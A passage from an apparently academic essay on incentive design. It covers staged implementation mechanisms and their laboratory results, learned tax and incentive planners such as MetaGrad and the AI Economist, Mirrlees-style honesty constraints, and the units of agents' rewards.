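3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and gets an offer to buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the 9. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

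The offer at 6 tests the buyer's announcement. If the good is worth 14, the buyer accepts, because accepting brings 8 and the coin toss only 7. If it is worth 10, the buyer refuses, because accepting brings 4 and the coin toss 5. The seller can work this out and therefore challenges only lies. Challenging a lie brings the seller 15 instead of 10, whereas challenging an honest "low" means paying a fine of 9 for half a chance at a good worth 10. A buyer who lies about a good worth 14 ends up with $14-6-9=-1$, and an honest one ends up with zero.

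Truth-telling is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which both parties act in their own interest at every stage, including stages they never reach.

However, the seller has to be certain of the value. Suppose instead that the buyer and the seller each receive a signal of the value that is almost always right, and that the buyer's signal is much more reliable. If the buyer always announced honestly, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that their own signal was wrong and would not challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal could announce "low", pay 10 and gain about 4. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, however rare the errors are. Aghion and colleagues also prove that no other equilibrium comes close to honest play as the errors become rarer.

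A slightly different pattern of errors allows an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges, expecting the buyer to refuse the offer at 6 and leave the seller with a fine. Aghion and colleagues prove that for every staged mechanism with finitely many states and choices, if its goal is not monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt about the state is enough to create a bad equilibrium. This seriously limits the use of such mechanisms with learning agents, which estimate payoffs from experience and so are never quite certain of them.

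*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fix using two-stage mechanisms in which participants report simultaneously. These mechanisms can achieve any goal under complete information and also withstand small amounts of doubt. Given the theorem of Aghion and colleagues, they presumably do not withstand every kind of doubt.

Another repair relies on a slight preference for honesty. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) gives an example in which two players both report the state. The first player's report determines the outcome, and the first player pays a fine if the two reports differ. The second player's report does not affect what that player gets, so even a tiny preference for honesty makes it best for the second player to report the truth. If the fine is large enough, the truth is then best for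 the first player too. But a reinforcement-learning agent has a preference for honesty only if its reward function includes one. Without it, an agent in the second player's position would do equally well with any report.

### What people do in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a staged mechanism on people in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announced a value, and the price was half the announced value. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and was offered the good at a new price, which was 25 after a "low" announcement and 75 after a "high" one. If the buyer refused the offer, the seller also paid a fine and the good was destroyed.

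The later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and less than 5% of honest announcements. Buyers accepted more than 90% of the offers that followed a lie and none of those that followed an honest announcement. But buyers with a good worth 70 lied more than 30% of the time.

At those rates, buyers earned less on average by lying. An honest buyer with a good worth 70 gained 35 if the seller accepted the announcement and lost 25 if the seller challenged it, averaging about 32. A liar gained 60 without a challenge and 20 with one, averaging about 24. But many buyers feared that sellers would challenge them for telling the truth. Even a buyer who expects a challenge after every lie does better by lying if they expect challenges to more than a quarter of honest announcements. When the experimenters barred challenges to "high" announcements,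 lying fell sharply.

The experimenters also measured the buyers' beliefs. Most buyers who told the truth believed lying would have earned them more, so much of the honesty in the experiment seems to have come from their own scruples rather than the mechanism.

Buyers lied more often when they were unsure of the value, as the theory predicts. When the signals were right 95% or 90% of the time, the share of buyers who announced "low" after a high signal rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. Buyers lied as often when the signals were right 99% of the time as when they were right 95% of the time.

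Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, found a different problem. In their experiment, the seller could first make a costly effort to raise the good's value, and the buyer then announced that value. Buyers tended to understate it slightly. Sellers seldom challenged these small lies, and with good reason, because buyers refused about 80% of the offers that followed such a challenge. After each refusal, both sides paid a fine and no trade took place.

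Refusing the offer cost the buyers little money. Suppose the good is worth 200, the buyer announces 190, and the offer after the challenge is 195. By refusing, the buyer gives up a gain of 5. The seller loses the 195 and the buyer's fine, and has to pay a fine as well. Even without counting the fines, a resentful buyer can take revenge by giving up less than 3 cents for each euro the seller loses. Two weeks before the experiment, the participants had filled in a questionnaire about how readily they return unkind treatment. Those who scored high were more likely to tell small lies as buyers, which makes sense if they already knew they would refuse the offer.

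Fehr and colleagues tested one version with lower prices and another with a smaller fine. Lowering the price that followed each announcement gave buyers a stronger reason to be honest. Buyers told fewer small lies but still refused many offers, and only 35% of the pairs kept the mechanism when they could opt out. With the smaller fine, buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time and refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies, and 36% of pairs kept the mechanism.

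A more thorough redesign worked better. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr, Powell and Wilkening report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with a new mechanism. According to their online appendix, it is designed to make sellers feel aggrieved exactly when they ought to challenge, so that resentment encourages them to do so. The two-stage mechanism of Chen, Holden and colleagues also did well in the laboratory, with and without uncertainty about the value. It produced more truth-telling and efficiency than several rival mechanisms, and participants were willing to use it when they had the choice.

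An agent rewarded only for its own earnings gains nothing from retaliation itself. If such agents stand in for people, one of the uses Yang and colleagues have in mind, a simulation could make a staged mechanism look better than it would be in practice. Doubt about the payoffs can also make the mechanism fail, even without resentment.

### When only obedience is left

In Escape Room, the planner does not need to ask the agents anything, because Yang and colleagues give it access to the agents' policy parameters, from which it can calculate how an incentive will change their behaviour. This is more information than an auctioneer could have about bidders. But the planner cannot pull the lever itself or order an agent to do so. It can only make pulling the lever worthwhile for an agent, so its problem is one of obedience.

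In the version with five agents, two are needed at the lever. Leaving earns an agent 10, and pulling costs it 1. If the planner pays 1.1 to any agent that pulls, an agent's reward depends on how many of the others pull.

| Others who pull | Reward for pulling | Reward for going to the door |
|---|---|---|
| none or one | 0.1 | 0 |
| two or more | 0.1 | 10 |

An agent does best to pull if fewer than two others do, and to go to the door otherwise. If three agents pull, each would rather go to the door, and if only one pulls, each of the others would rather pull too. The only stable arrangements in which every agent sticks to one action are therefore those with exactly two pullers.

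Yang and colleagues score the planner by adding up the agents' original rewards and subtracting what it pays out. With $n$ agents, $m$ of them needed at the lever, and a payment of $1+\epsilon$ to each puller, the best possible score is

$$10(n-m) - m - m(1+\epsilon).$$

For five agents and two pullers, this is $30-2-2(1+\epsilon)$, or just under 26. The planner that Yang and colleagues trained comes close to this value.

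Any of ten pairs of agents could pull the lever. Which pair does so matters a lot to the agents, since a puller gains almost nothing and the others gain 10 each, but it doesn't matter to the planner, because all five have the same cost. The planner attaches its payment to the lever rather than to a particular agent, and it can let the agents work out who pulls by trial and error. The agents have nothing to report, so Yang and colleagues' first reason holds.

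### When the cost of pulling is private

However, not all their simulations have complete information. In Gather-Trade-Build, their simulated economy, agents differ in skill, and the planner sees their incomes and possessions but not their skills or utility functions. A similar change to Escape Room shows the effect of hiding this information.

Suppose the five agents lose 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 by pulling the lever, and each knows only its own cost. The planner wants the first two to pull, which leaves the group with $30-1.5=28.5$. If the last two pulled, the group would have only 25. So the planner asks all five for their costs, has the two with the lowest reports pull, and pays only them.

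To make honesty a dominant strategy, the planner has to use the same kind of threshold payment as in an auction. The first two agents are each chosen as long as they report less than 1.5, the third-lowest cost. An agent whose cost was exactly 1.5 would have to be indifferent between pulling and leaving. Since leaving is worth 10, the payment $t$ must satisfy

$$t - 1.5 = 10, \qquad t = 11.5.$$

The two pullers then gain 11 and 10.5, slightly more than the 10 the others get. With a smaller payment, say 2, the first agent would gain 1.5 by being honest and 10 by claiming a cost of 5.

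The planner pays out 23 to get honest reports, and its score falls to 5.5. If it knew the costs, it could pay the two pullers just over 0.5 and just over 1, for a score of almost 27. Even if it knew only that no cost was above 3, it would do better to name two agents without asking their costs and pay each a little over 3. Its score would be about 19 if it picked the two with the highest costs, and higher for any other pair.

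The payments have to be so large because the planner pays only the pullers. Honesty depends on an agent receiving 11.5 more for pulling than for leaving. A planner that could charge each agent 10 for leaving would need to pay each puller only 1.5.

Escape Room allows neither solution, since the planner can only add an amount between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward. An agent that pulls therefore ends up with less than 2, and one that leaves ends up with at least 10. If an agent's own report decided whether it pulled or left, it would always give the report that let it leave, whatever its cost. So no truthful rule without lotteries can let an agent's report decide this. The planner could let other agents' reports decide, but if the costs are independent, those reports contain no information about the agent's own cost. On average, the pullers' costs would be no lower than if the planner had named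 the best pair in advance. The planner might also name the agents with costs of 2 and 3, who would refuse to pull for any payment it could make.

With a lottery, the planner can make limited use of agents' reports, because it can pay an agent to accept a slightly higher chance of having to pull. To separate agents with costs above 1.5 from those with costs below, it must pay 11.5 times the increase in that chance. It can pay at most 2, so it can raise the chance by at most about 17 percentage points.

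The planner can also learn about the agents' costs from what they do. If it pays 1.1 to anyone who pulls, only the agents with costs of 0.5 and 1 can gain by pulling, and those are the two it wants. But it does not know that 1.1 is the right amount. Suppose it starts low and raises the payment until the door opens. The agent with a cost of 1 could hold back until the payment passes 1.5, let the agent with a cost of 1.5 pull instead, and leave with 10 rather than the 0.1 it would gain by pulling for 1.1. It would then have misrepresented its cost without reporting anything, but only an agent that looks beyond its immediate reward would do this.

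The limit of 2 is a problem even if the agents know one another's costs and only the planner does not. Suppose the third agent's cost falls from 1.5 to 0.9. The planner would now like it to pull in place of the agent with a cost of 1. But the third agent still prefers leaving with 10 to pulling for less than 2, and the other agents' preferences have not changed. No agent ranks the old arrangement lower than before, yet the planner no longer wants it, so the planner's goal is not monotonic. By Maskin's theorem, no mechanism without lotteries can achieve it in every equilibrium. The planner could still ask all five agents for everyone's costs and ignore any single report that disagrees with the other four, which would make honesty an equilibrium. But it would be another equilibrium for all the agents to report the same false costs, and this could send the wrong pair to the lever.

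## Planners that learn incentives in simulated economies

In Escape Room, anyone who knows that pulling the lever costs 1 can work out that the payment has to be slightly more than 1. Yang and colleagues want a planner that finds such payments in worlds too complicated to solve by hand, by trying out incentives on agents that are still learning themselves. They write the task as two nested problems:

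$$\max_{\eta}\; J^{\mathrm{ID}}(\eta;\theta) \quad \text{where each } \theta^i \text{ maximizes } J^i(\theta;\eta).$$

Here $\theta^i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s neural network policy, and $\eta$ are those of the planner's network, which turns the agents' situation and actions into incentives. $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, including incentives, over an episode (one full run of the simulation). $J^{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the planner's score, a measure of how well the group does minus the cost of the incentives.

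Taken literally, this requires the planner to fix its incentives, let the agents train until they stop improving, record the result, change the incentives slightly and repeat. Training takes thousands of episodes, so this would be far too slow. Yang and colleagues' method, MetaGrad, instead adjusts the incentives after every learning step the agents take.

### Looking ahead through a learning step

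One round of the method has four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and collect their rewards, including the planner's incentives.
2. Each agent takes one learning step.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. The planner calculates how slightly different incentives would have changed the agents' learning step, and how that would have affected the group in the new episode. It then adjusts $\eta$ in the direction that raises its score.

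The new episode also serves as the starting point of the next round, which saves time. In symbols, if $\alpha$ is the size of the agents' learning step and $\psi$ the cost of the incentives, the agents' new parameters and the planner's gradient are

$$\hat\theta^i(\eta) = \theta^i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^i} J^i(\theta;\eta), \qquad \nabla_\eta J^{\mathrm{ID}} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta^i}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^i} J^{\mathrm{ID}} \;-\; \nabla_\eta \psi .$$

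The factor $\partial \hat\theta^i/\partial \eta$ measures how the incentives change what agent $i$ learns, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta^i} J^{\mathrm{ID}}$ measures how a change in that agent's policy affects the group. Researchers call the planner's gradient a meta-gradient because it passes through the agents' gradient step.

Suppose, for example, that one agent has to pull the lever so that another can leave. Its policy is a single number $\theta$, and it pulls with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is one half when $\theta=0$. With a payment of 0.5, the agent still loses 0.5 by pulling, so a learning step with $\alpha=1$ lowers $\theta$ to $-0.125$ and the chance of pulling to 46.9%. With a payment of 0.6, the chance would have fallen only to 47.5%. Each pull is worth 9 to the two agents together, so the extra 0.1 would have raised their expected reward in the next episode by about 0.056.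 The planner can calculate this gain and so find that it should pay more, even while the agent still loses by pulling.

Because the agent pulls about half the time, the extra payment also costs the planner about 0.05, which leaves a weak net signal. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues adjust for cost separately, with a learning rate about one thirteenth of the rate for the group's welfare. This probably keeps the planner from cutting its payments before the agents have learned to cooperate.

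The planner looks only one learning step ahead. Yang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to know where the agents' learning would end under each set of incentives, because the incentives will change long before then. But the planner needs the agents' policy parameters and gradients, which rival firms in a shared market would be unlikely to give it. Yang and colleagues suggest using models fitted to the agents' observed behaviour instead, as some earlier methods do, but their own experiments use the real parameters.

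### Why an ordinary planner learns so little

An alternative is to train the planner by ordinary reinforcement learning too. Its actions are the payments it makes, and training makes a payment more likely if a high score follows in the same episode.

Agents in Escape Room don't see the payments in advance, and they revise their policies only after the episode ends. A payment therefore cannot change what they do in the episode for which the planner is scored, and only lowers that score by the amount paid. Any benefit comes many episodes later, when the planner may be paying something quite different. Payments below 1 are even less informative, because the agents learn not to pull, the door stays shut and the planner never receives the reward it is supposed to bring about.

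Yang and colleagues conclude that such a planner can learn only by "serendipity". It must make a useful payment, then happen to make it again in a later episode when the agents have already started to cooperate, so that the right payment gets the credit.

Their experiments, which ran each method eight times in Escape Room, support this explanation. MetaGrad reached the best possible score in the five-agent game and in a ten-agent game that needed five agents at the lever, where it scored about 40. In a two-agent version, the agent that ended up at the lever received slightly more than 1 in most episodes, and the planner's payments to the other agent fell to zero.

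Yang and colleagues tried the ordinary planner with a continuous range of payments and with several fixed menus, one of which contained only 0 and 1.1. Even with those two choices, it solved the game in only one of eight runs. That run used the same random seed they had used to tune the method's settings, so its success may be due more to the tuning than to the method. They also tested an older planner by Tobias Baumann and colleagues, which predicts the agents' next learning step but does not check the prediction against what the updated agents actually do. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable, so they stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

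In Cleanup, two agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a nearby river, and an agent that goes to clear the waste leaves the apples to the other. Over ten runs, MetaGrad learned to reward one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples, and the pair's total reward was high. Under the ordinary planner, the agents cleaned occasionally but then rushed to compete for any apples that appeared, and their total reward was low.

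### An economy with a learning tax authority

Yang and colleagues took their third test world, Gather-Trade-Build, from Zheng, Trott and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2022). That project, at the software company Salesforce, trains a tax planner and a population of workers together. The workers gather and trade wood and stone, and use them to build houses. Each worker's building skill determines how many coins it earns per house. Every action takes effort, which lowers the worker's reward. Coins raise the reward, but each extra coin adds less as the worker gets richer.

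At the start of each tax year, the planner sets the rates for seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the taxes and shares the revenue equally among the workers. One of the planner's goals is to maximize productivity times equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. The other goal is to maximize a sum of the workers' utilities that gives poorer workers more weight.

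This planner learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its task is easier than the planner's task in Escape Room because, as Yang and colleagues point out, workers can earn something at any tax rate, so the planner's score always reflects their behaviour. The workers also see the current rates and can respond to them within the same episode, if they have learned how.

Zheng and colleagues therefore prepare the workers carefully. They first train them without taxes and gradually increase the penalty for effort, so that unskilled beginners do not learn to stay idle. They then expose the workers to highly random tax rates, with a cap that rises over time. The planner starts to optimize its rates only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve, partly because workers who responded badly to taxes distorted its score. Joint training lasts a billion steps, according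 to Zheng, Trott and colleagues' 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist*.

The main benchmark is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax on an extra coin earned at income $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

$G(z)$ is the weight the planner gives to people who earn more than $z$. The elasticity $e(z)$ measures how strongly people reduce their income when the tax rises. The factor $a(z)$ compares the income earned around $z$, where the tax discourages work, with the number of people above $z$, who pay it anyway. In a simple economy where 100 workers each choose their hours once, the formula's assumptions hold, and the learning planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula.

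In Gather-Trade-Build, the learned planner did better than the tax formula. With four workers, it raised the weighted sum of utilities by 8% and productivity times equality by 12%. With ten workers, the improvements were 2% and 8.6%. Repeated runs in the same setting led to similar tax rates, which suggests that the gains were not due to chance.

The formula assumes that each worker responds to taxes independently, but the workers trade with one another. When the planner taxed high incomes more heavily, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, so the least skilled workers earned less from selling them, even though their own incomes were never near that bracket. The standard method of estimating elasticity from incomes and taxes gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better value, which makes their comparison fairly generous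 to the formula.

The workers also learned to exploit the schedule by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This reduced their tax because the planner had set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates above them. Suppose a schedule takes half of the first 100 coins and a tenth of the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one who earns all 200 in a single year pays only 60. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under rates modelled on US federal income tax, which rise with income.

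### The early peak

Yang and colleagues ran MetaGrad four times in a smaller version of this economy, with productivity times equality as its goal. They compared it with the US rates and with their own implementation of the AI Economist's planner. When all the workers started from scratch, MetaGrad produced the highest welfare. Incomes were less equal than under the US rates, but workers built and traded more, and even less skilled workers had higher incomes, both before and after redistribution.

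The results were less clear when the workers had first trained without taxes. MetaGrad still beat the ordinary planner, and it beat the US rates in three runs out of four. In the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. The ordinary planner never permanently overtook the US rates, although Zheng and colleagues had found that it did. Yang and colleagues suspect that suddenly introducing a tax planner disrupted the workers' behavior. Shorter training may also explain the result. They measured the workers' activity after 200,000 episodes of 100 steps, or 20 million steps. That is a fiftieth of the training in the original project, where the planner hadn't begun to optimize by that point. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do better with ample training.

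Yang and colleagues examined three moments in one of the MetaGrad runs. Measured welfare was highest after only 1,300 episodes. The planner had imposed high taxes on the most skilled workers, so everyone had nearly the same income after redistribution, and the workers had not yet reacted. When they did, productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point at around 8,900 episodes. The planner changed its rates, and between 25,000 and 100,000 episodes productivity recovered while equality stayed roughly constant. By the end, the rates resembled those in the US but were much lower for incomes between 39 and 84 coins.

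Yang and colleagues write that the planner had found a way in which welfare "can be artificially inflated". Its method probably contributed to this, because a calculation that looks only one learning step ahead captures all of the immediate gain in equality but only a small part of the fall in output that follows as the workers keep learning. The episode supports their case for studying dynamics, since an analysis of equilibria alone would have missed both the peak and the slump. It also shows that welfare figures can be very misleading before the agents have adjusted to the rules.

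### Getting agents to respond

Later projects have dealt with this problem in several ways, one of which is to wait longer between changes to the tax rates. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers and the planner with language models, which learn from a written record of earlier choices and results instead of by adjusting a network. Each of 100 workers has a biography based on US census data and chooses how many hours to work. When the planner changed the tax rates every 8 steps, welfare reached 62% of the best known level. With 128 steps between changes it reached 90%, and waiting longer made no difference. By that point, the workers had stopped gaining from further changes to their hours.

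The planner's rates raised welfare by 93% compared with the US rates. In the economy with seven tax brackets, a search inspired by Saez's formula raised welfare by 114%, and the formula also did better than the planner in a simpler economy with three brackets. These results contradict the abstract, where Karten and colleagues write that the planner improves on Saez's approach. However, the comparison favored the Saez schedules, because the search for them started from the language model's rates.

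Some of these workers also judge whether they are satisfied with their taxes. An entrepreneur, for example, might check whether it keeps at least 65% of the next dollar it earns. Dissatisfaction lowers the worker's utility, which counts towards the planner's score, so the judgment is a sort of report. However, the worker is following its biography, and the tax system does not reward accurate answers.

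Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, leave out the learning process. One neural network outputs changes to a game's payoffs, and another, trained beforehand on many games, predicts the resulting equilibrium. The designer adjusts the first network by taking the gradient through the predicted equilibrium, whereas MetaGrad takes it through a learning step.

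Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria and a looser version of the same idea. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from the recommendation. A game may have many such equilibria, so they pick the most random one, which makes the prediction unique. Equilibria of this family also arise when players learn through repeated play with no-regret algorithms, whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single fixed action in hindsight.

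A single network handled games with two to sixteen actions per player, but these were one-shot games, much simpler than a trading economy. Thoma and colleagues point out that the AI Economist does not guarantee that its agents reach an equilibrium. Their own approach leaves out how agents reach equilibrium, which is what Yang and colleagues wanted to study. In two of its three tests, the designer's network also receives the original payoffs as input. If the players had to supply those payoffs themselves, they might gain by misreporting them.

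A planner can also start by measuring how agents respond. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, the principal does not know the agent's rewards. It first estimates which payments will get the agent to take each action, then uses them to steer the agent's behaviour. If the agent learns well enough and explores enough, the average loss of welfare shrinks towards zero. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that another two-level method converges on a class of incentive problems, whereas the evidence for MetaGrad is experimental.

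The results also depend on the kind of agent. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, built similar economies with reinforcement-learning agents and with language models that act out a role instead of maximizing a reward. The reinforcement-learning agents built the most, relative to trading, under a mixed system in which they voted and the government followed the vote. The language-model workers seemed to build the most under a fully collectivist system when the goal of the model running the simulation was equality, and under a fully libertarian one when its goal was productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory, but the difference in results is a reason for caution when simulated workers stand in for people.

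### Skills that the planner cannot see

The planner in the tax economy cannot see the workers' skills, so it faces a version of an older problem about private information. A government wants to help people who can earn little at the expense of those who can earn a lot, but it sees only what people earn, and a skilled person can choose to earn less. According to Econlib's biography of the economist James Mirrlees, Vickrey posed this problem but could not solve it. Mirrlees (1971) found a way to solve it in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*.

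Suppose two workers have skills 1 and 2. A worker with skill $s$ who consumes $c$ and produces $y$ has utility $c-(y/s)^2/2$, where the second term is the disutility of effort. Output minus this disutility is largest at $y=s^2$, so the efficient outputs are 1 and 4, with disutilities of 0.5 and 2. Total utility is then $5-2.5=2.5$. A planner that observes the skills can require these outputs and allocate consumption of 1.75 to the less skilled worker and 3.25 to the more skilled one, so that each has a utility of 1.25.

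If the planner does not know who is skilled, this plan fails. The skilled worker can produce 1 at an effort cost of only 0.125, consume 1.75 and enjoy a utility of 1.625. To prevent this imitation, the planner has to choose consumption levels $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that

$$c_2 - 2 \;\ge\; c_1 - 0.125.$$

This is an honesty constraint in which workers choose an output instead of a bid. Since total consumption is 5, the most equal division that satisfies the constraint gives the unskilled worker 1.5625 and the skilled worker 3.4375, for utilities of 1.0625 and 1.4375.

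| Plan | Outputs | Utility of unskilled worker | Utility of skilled worker | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Equal split, skills known | 1 and 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Most equal split at the same outputs, skills hidden | 1 and 4 | 1.0625 | 1.4375 | 2.5 |
| Best plan for the unskilled worker, skills hidden | 0.57 and 4 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 2.41 |

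The planner can help the unskilled worker further by having them produce less, as in the last row. This reduces total utility, but it makes imitation less attractive to the skilled worker, who saves less effort compared with the unskilled worker when output is low. The planner can then redistribute more.

To get these outputs through taxes, the planner has to take 43% of the unskilled worker's last unit of output and none of the skilled worker's. The rates that MetaGrad learned without prior training of the workers follow a similar pattern. They were much higher than the US rates in the lowest bracket and lower in the next, and in one run the top bracket had the lowest rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the high rate at the bottom may have discouraged workers from settling there, which is also why the rate is high in the two-worker example. The resemblance is only rough, since their economy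 also has trade and their planner has a different goal.

A tax schedule doesn't require anyone to report their skill. The planner can implement the third plan by paying 0.5625 to anyone who earns 1, charging 0.5625 to anyone who earns 4, and taxing all other incomes so heavily that nobody chooses them. By earning 4, the skilled worker does the equivalent of truthfully reporting a skill of 2. Zheng and colleagues take the same view of their economy, writing that the incentive constraints "are represented through the rational behavior of agents". Economists still write out the constraint. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for example, includes one that prevents workers of one type from mimicking the other in an economy where AI is an input to production.

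So the honesty constraint applies in Yang and colleagues' own largest experiment, but the planner can leave it to the workers' choices instead of building it into a questionnaire.

The workers' skills are also not fully hidden from MetaGrad. To calculate its gradient, it repeats the workers' reward calculations and learning steps, which depend on their utility functions and on observations that include their skills. The tax rule it produces cannot use this information directly, because it must charge the same tax to everyone with the same income. That restriction alone would let the skilled worker imitate the unskilled one, even if the planner knew each worker's skill.

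Leaving the constraint to the workers is safe only if they have learned to respond well. Suppose the planner taxes all income at 100% and shares the revenue equally, while the two workers go on producing 1 and 4 out of habit. Productivity is 5 and equality is 1, so the planner's score is 5, compared with 2 when there are no taxes. But each worker keeps only half of anything extra they produce. Once they have learned this, they produce 0.5 and 2, and the score falls to 2.5. With a tax of two thirds, the score after the workers adapted would have been 2.67. A planner that compared the two rates before the workers adapted would choose 100%, the worse rate, much as MetaGrad chose wrongly at its early peak.

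The workers can also respond only in ways that the simulation allows. Those in the AI Economist can shift income between years, but Zheng and colleagues state that they cannot hide it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax policies in this work depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on there being no responses outside the modelled actions. Real tax authorities rely partly on what people declare. If the skilled worker in the third plan could produce 4 and declare 1, they would collect 0.5625 instead of paying it, and their utility would rise from 1.4375 to 2.5625. Without audits or other evidence, only a tax that is the same for every declared income gives them no reason to lie, and such a tax cannot redistribute anything.

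## When the incentive is part of the agent's reward

A planner keeps changing the payments and taxes that enter the agents' reward functions, so the agents may have no fixed private valuations. This is the second reason Yang and colleagues give for setting incentive compatibility aside. Whether the valuations are fixed depends on how the incentive enters the reward.

In the simplest case, the planner adds its incentive to what the agent would have earned anyway:

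$$R^i(s,\mathbf{a},u) = r^i(s,\mathbf{a}) + u^i.$$

Yang and colleagues call such additive incentives "the common case" and give highway tolls as an example. The incentives in Escape Room are also additive. A larger incentive for pulling the lever raises the total reward for pulling it, but the agent's own reward $r$ for doing so stays at $-1$.

The same thing happens in an auction. A bidder with a valuation of 10 gains 3 by buying the painting at a price of 7 and loses 1 by buying it at 11, but the valuation is 10 in both cases. In the formula above, $r$ corresponds to the valuation and $u$ to the transfer, with the sign reversed because the planner pays the agent. Garrido-Merchán also matches a transfer with an extra term in the reward. An agent's payoff can therefore change with the payment while its valuation stays fixed, as happens with Vickrey's bidders.

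Agents that act over many steps do not change this. Let $\gamma$ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When all the agents follow the policies $\pi$, agent $i$ expects a total of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R^i_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u^i_t\Big].$$

The first term on the right is the agent's valuation of $\pi$, and the planner's incentives do not appear in it. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) uses this split to extend VCG to decisions over time. A seller chooses a policy that affects several agents, and each agent's payoff is its expected total reward minus a price. The agents report their reward functions, and honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report. Only the seller acts in that model. The agents in Escape Room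 have valuations in the same sense, but because they choose their own actions, their planner also has to satisfy an obedience constraint.

### The unit of a reward

VCG adds up valuations, so they must be in a common unit. Bidders in an auction state theirs in money, but a programmer can write an agent's reward function on any scale.

Suppose a planner must choose between X and Y. Agent 1 gains 3 from X and nothing from Y, and agent 2 gains 4 from Y and nothing from X. VCG chooses Y, because 4 is more than 3. If agent 1's programmer doubles all its rewards, X is worth 6 to it, and VCG chooses X. But agent 1 would behave the same way in any task of its own, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

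In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) raise this objection to adding up reward functions. They prefer voting rules that use only each agent's ranking of the possible policies, because doubling an agent's rewards doesn't change its ranking. But voting rules can also reward agents for misreporting their preferences, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows.

Payments are another option, because an agent weighs them against the rest of its reward. For example, the planner could offer agent 1 a payment to give up X.

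| Change to agent 1's reward function | Reward from X | Reward from one unit of payment | Smallest payment that makes up for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Everything doubled | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the reward from X doubled | 6 | 1 | 6 |

If the programmer doubles all of agent 1's rewards, including the reward from payments, agent 1 still values X at 3 units of payment, so VCG should still choose Y. If the programmer doubles only the reward from X, agent 1 values X at 6 units. Its preferences have changed, and VCG should take that change into account. An additive incentive therefore sets the unit in which valuations are measured, as money does in an auction.

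Making the incentive part of an agent's reward does not make the agents' welfare comparable. In Escape Room, the planner's score is the sum of the agents' original rewards, so doubling one agent's rewards would still make that agent count twice as much.

The effect of a payment depends on the exchange rate between payment and reward. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes 1 unit of time, and the second takes $x$ when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. Everyone takes the second road, since it is never slower, so every trip takes 1 unit. A toll of $x$ on the second road splits the traffic evenly and cuts the average time to 0.75, the lowest possible. This assumes that drivers mind a unit of toll as much as a unit of delay. If they minded it only half as much, two thirds of them would take the second road, and the average time would be about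 0.78.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

A planner that does not know $r$ could try to infer it from an agent's behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long had methods for the same task, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields face the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

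We can infer very little about an agent's reward from its best policy in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we can never rule out that the agent gets the same reward everywhere, because any behaviour would then be optimal. Potential shaping creates a less obvious ambiguity. Suppose a programmer adds 5 to an agent's reward for entering a room and subtracts 5 for leaving. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the agent has to leave eventually, the two amounts cancel and the best policy stays the same. With discounting, the programmer has to adjust the amounts slightly to keep the policy unchanged.

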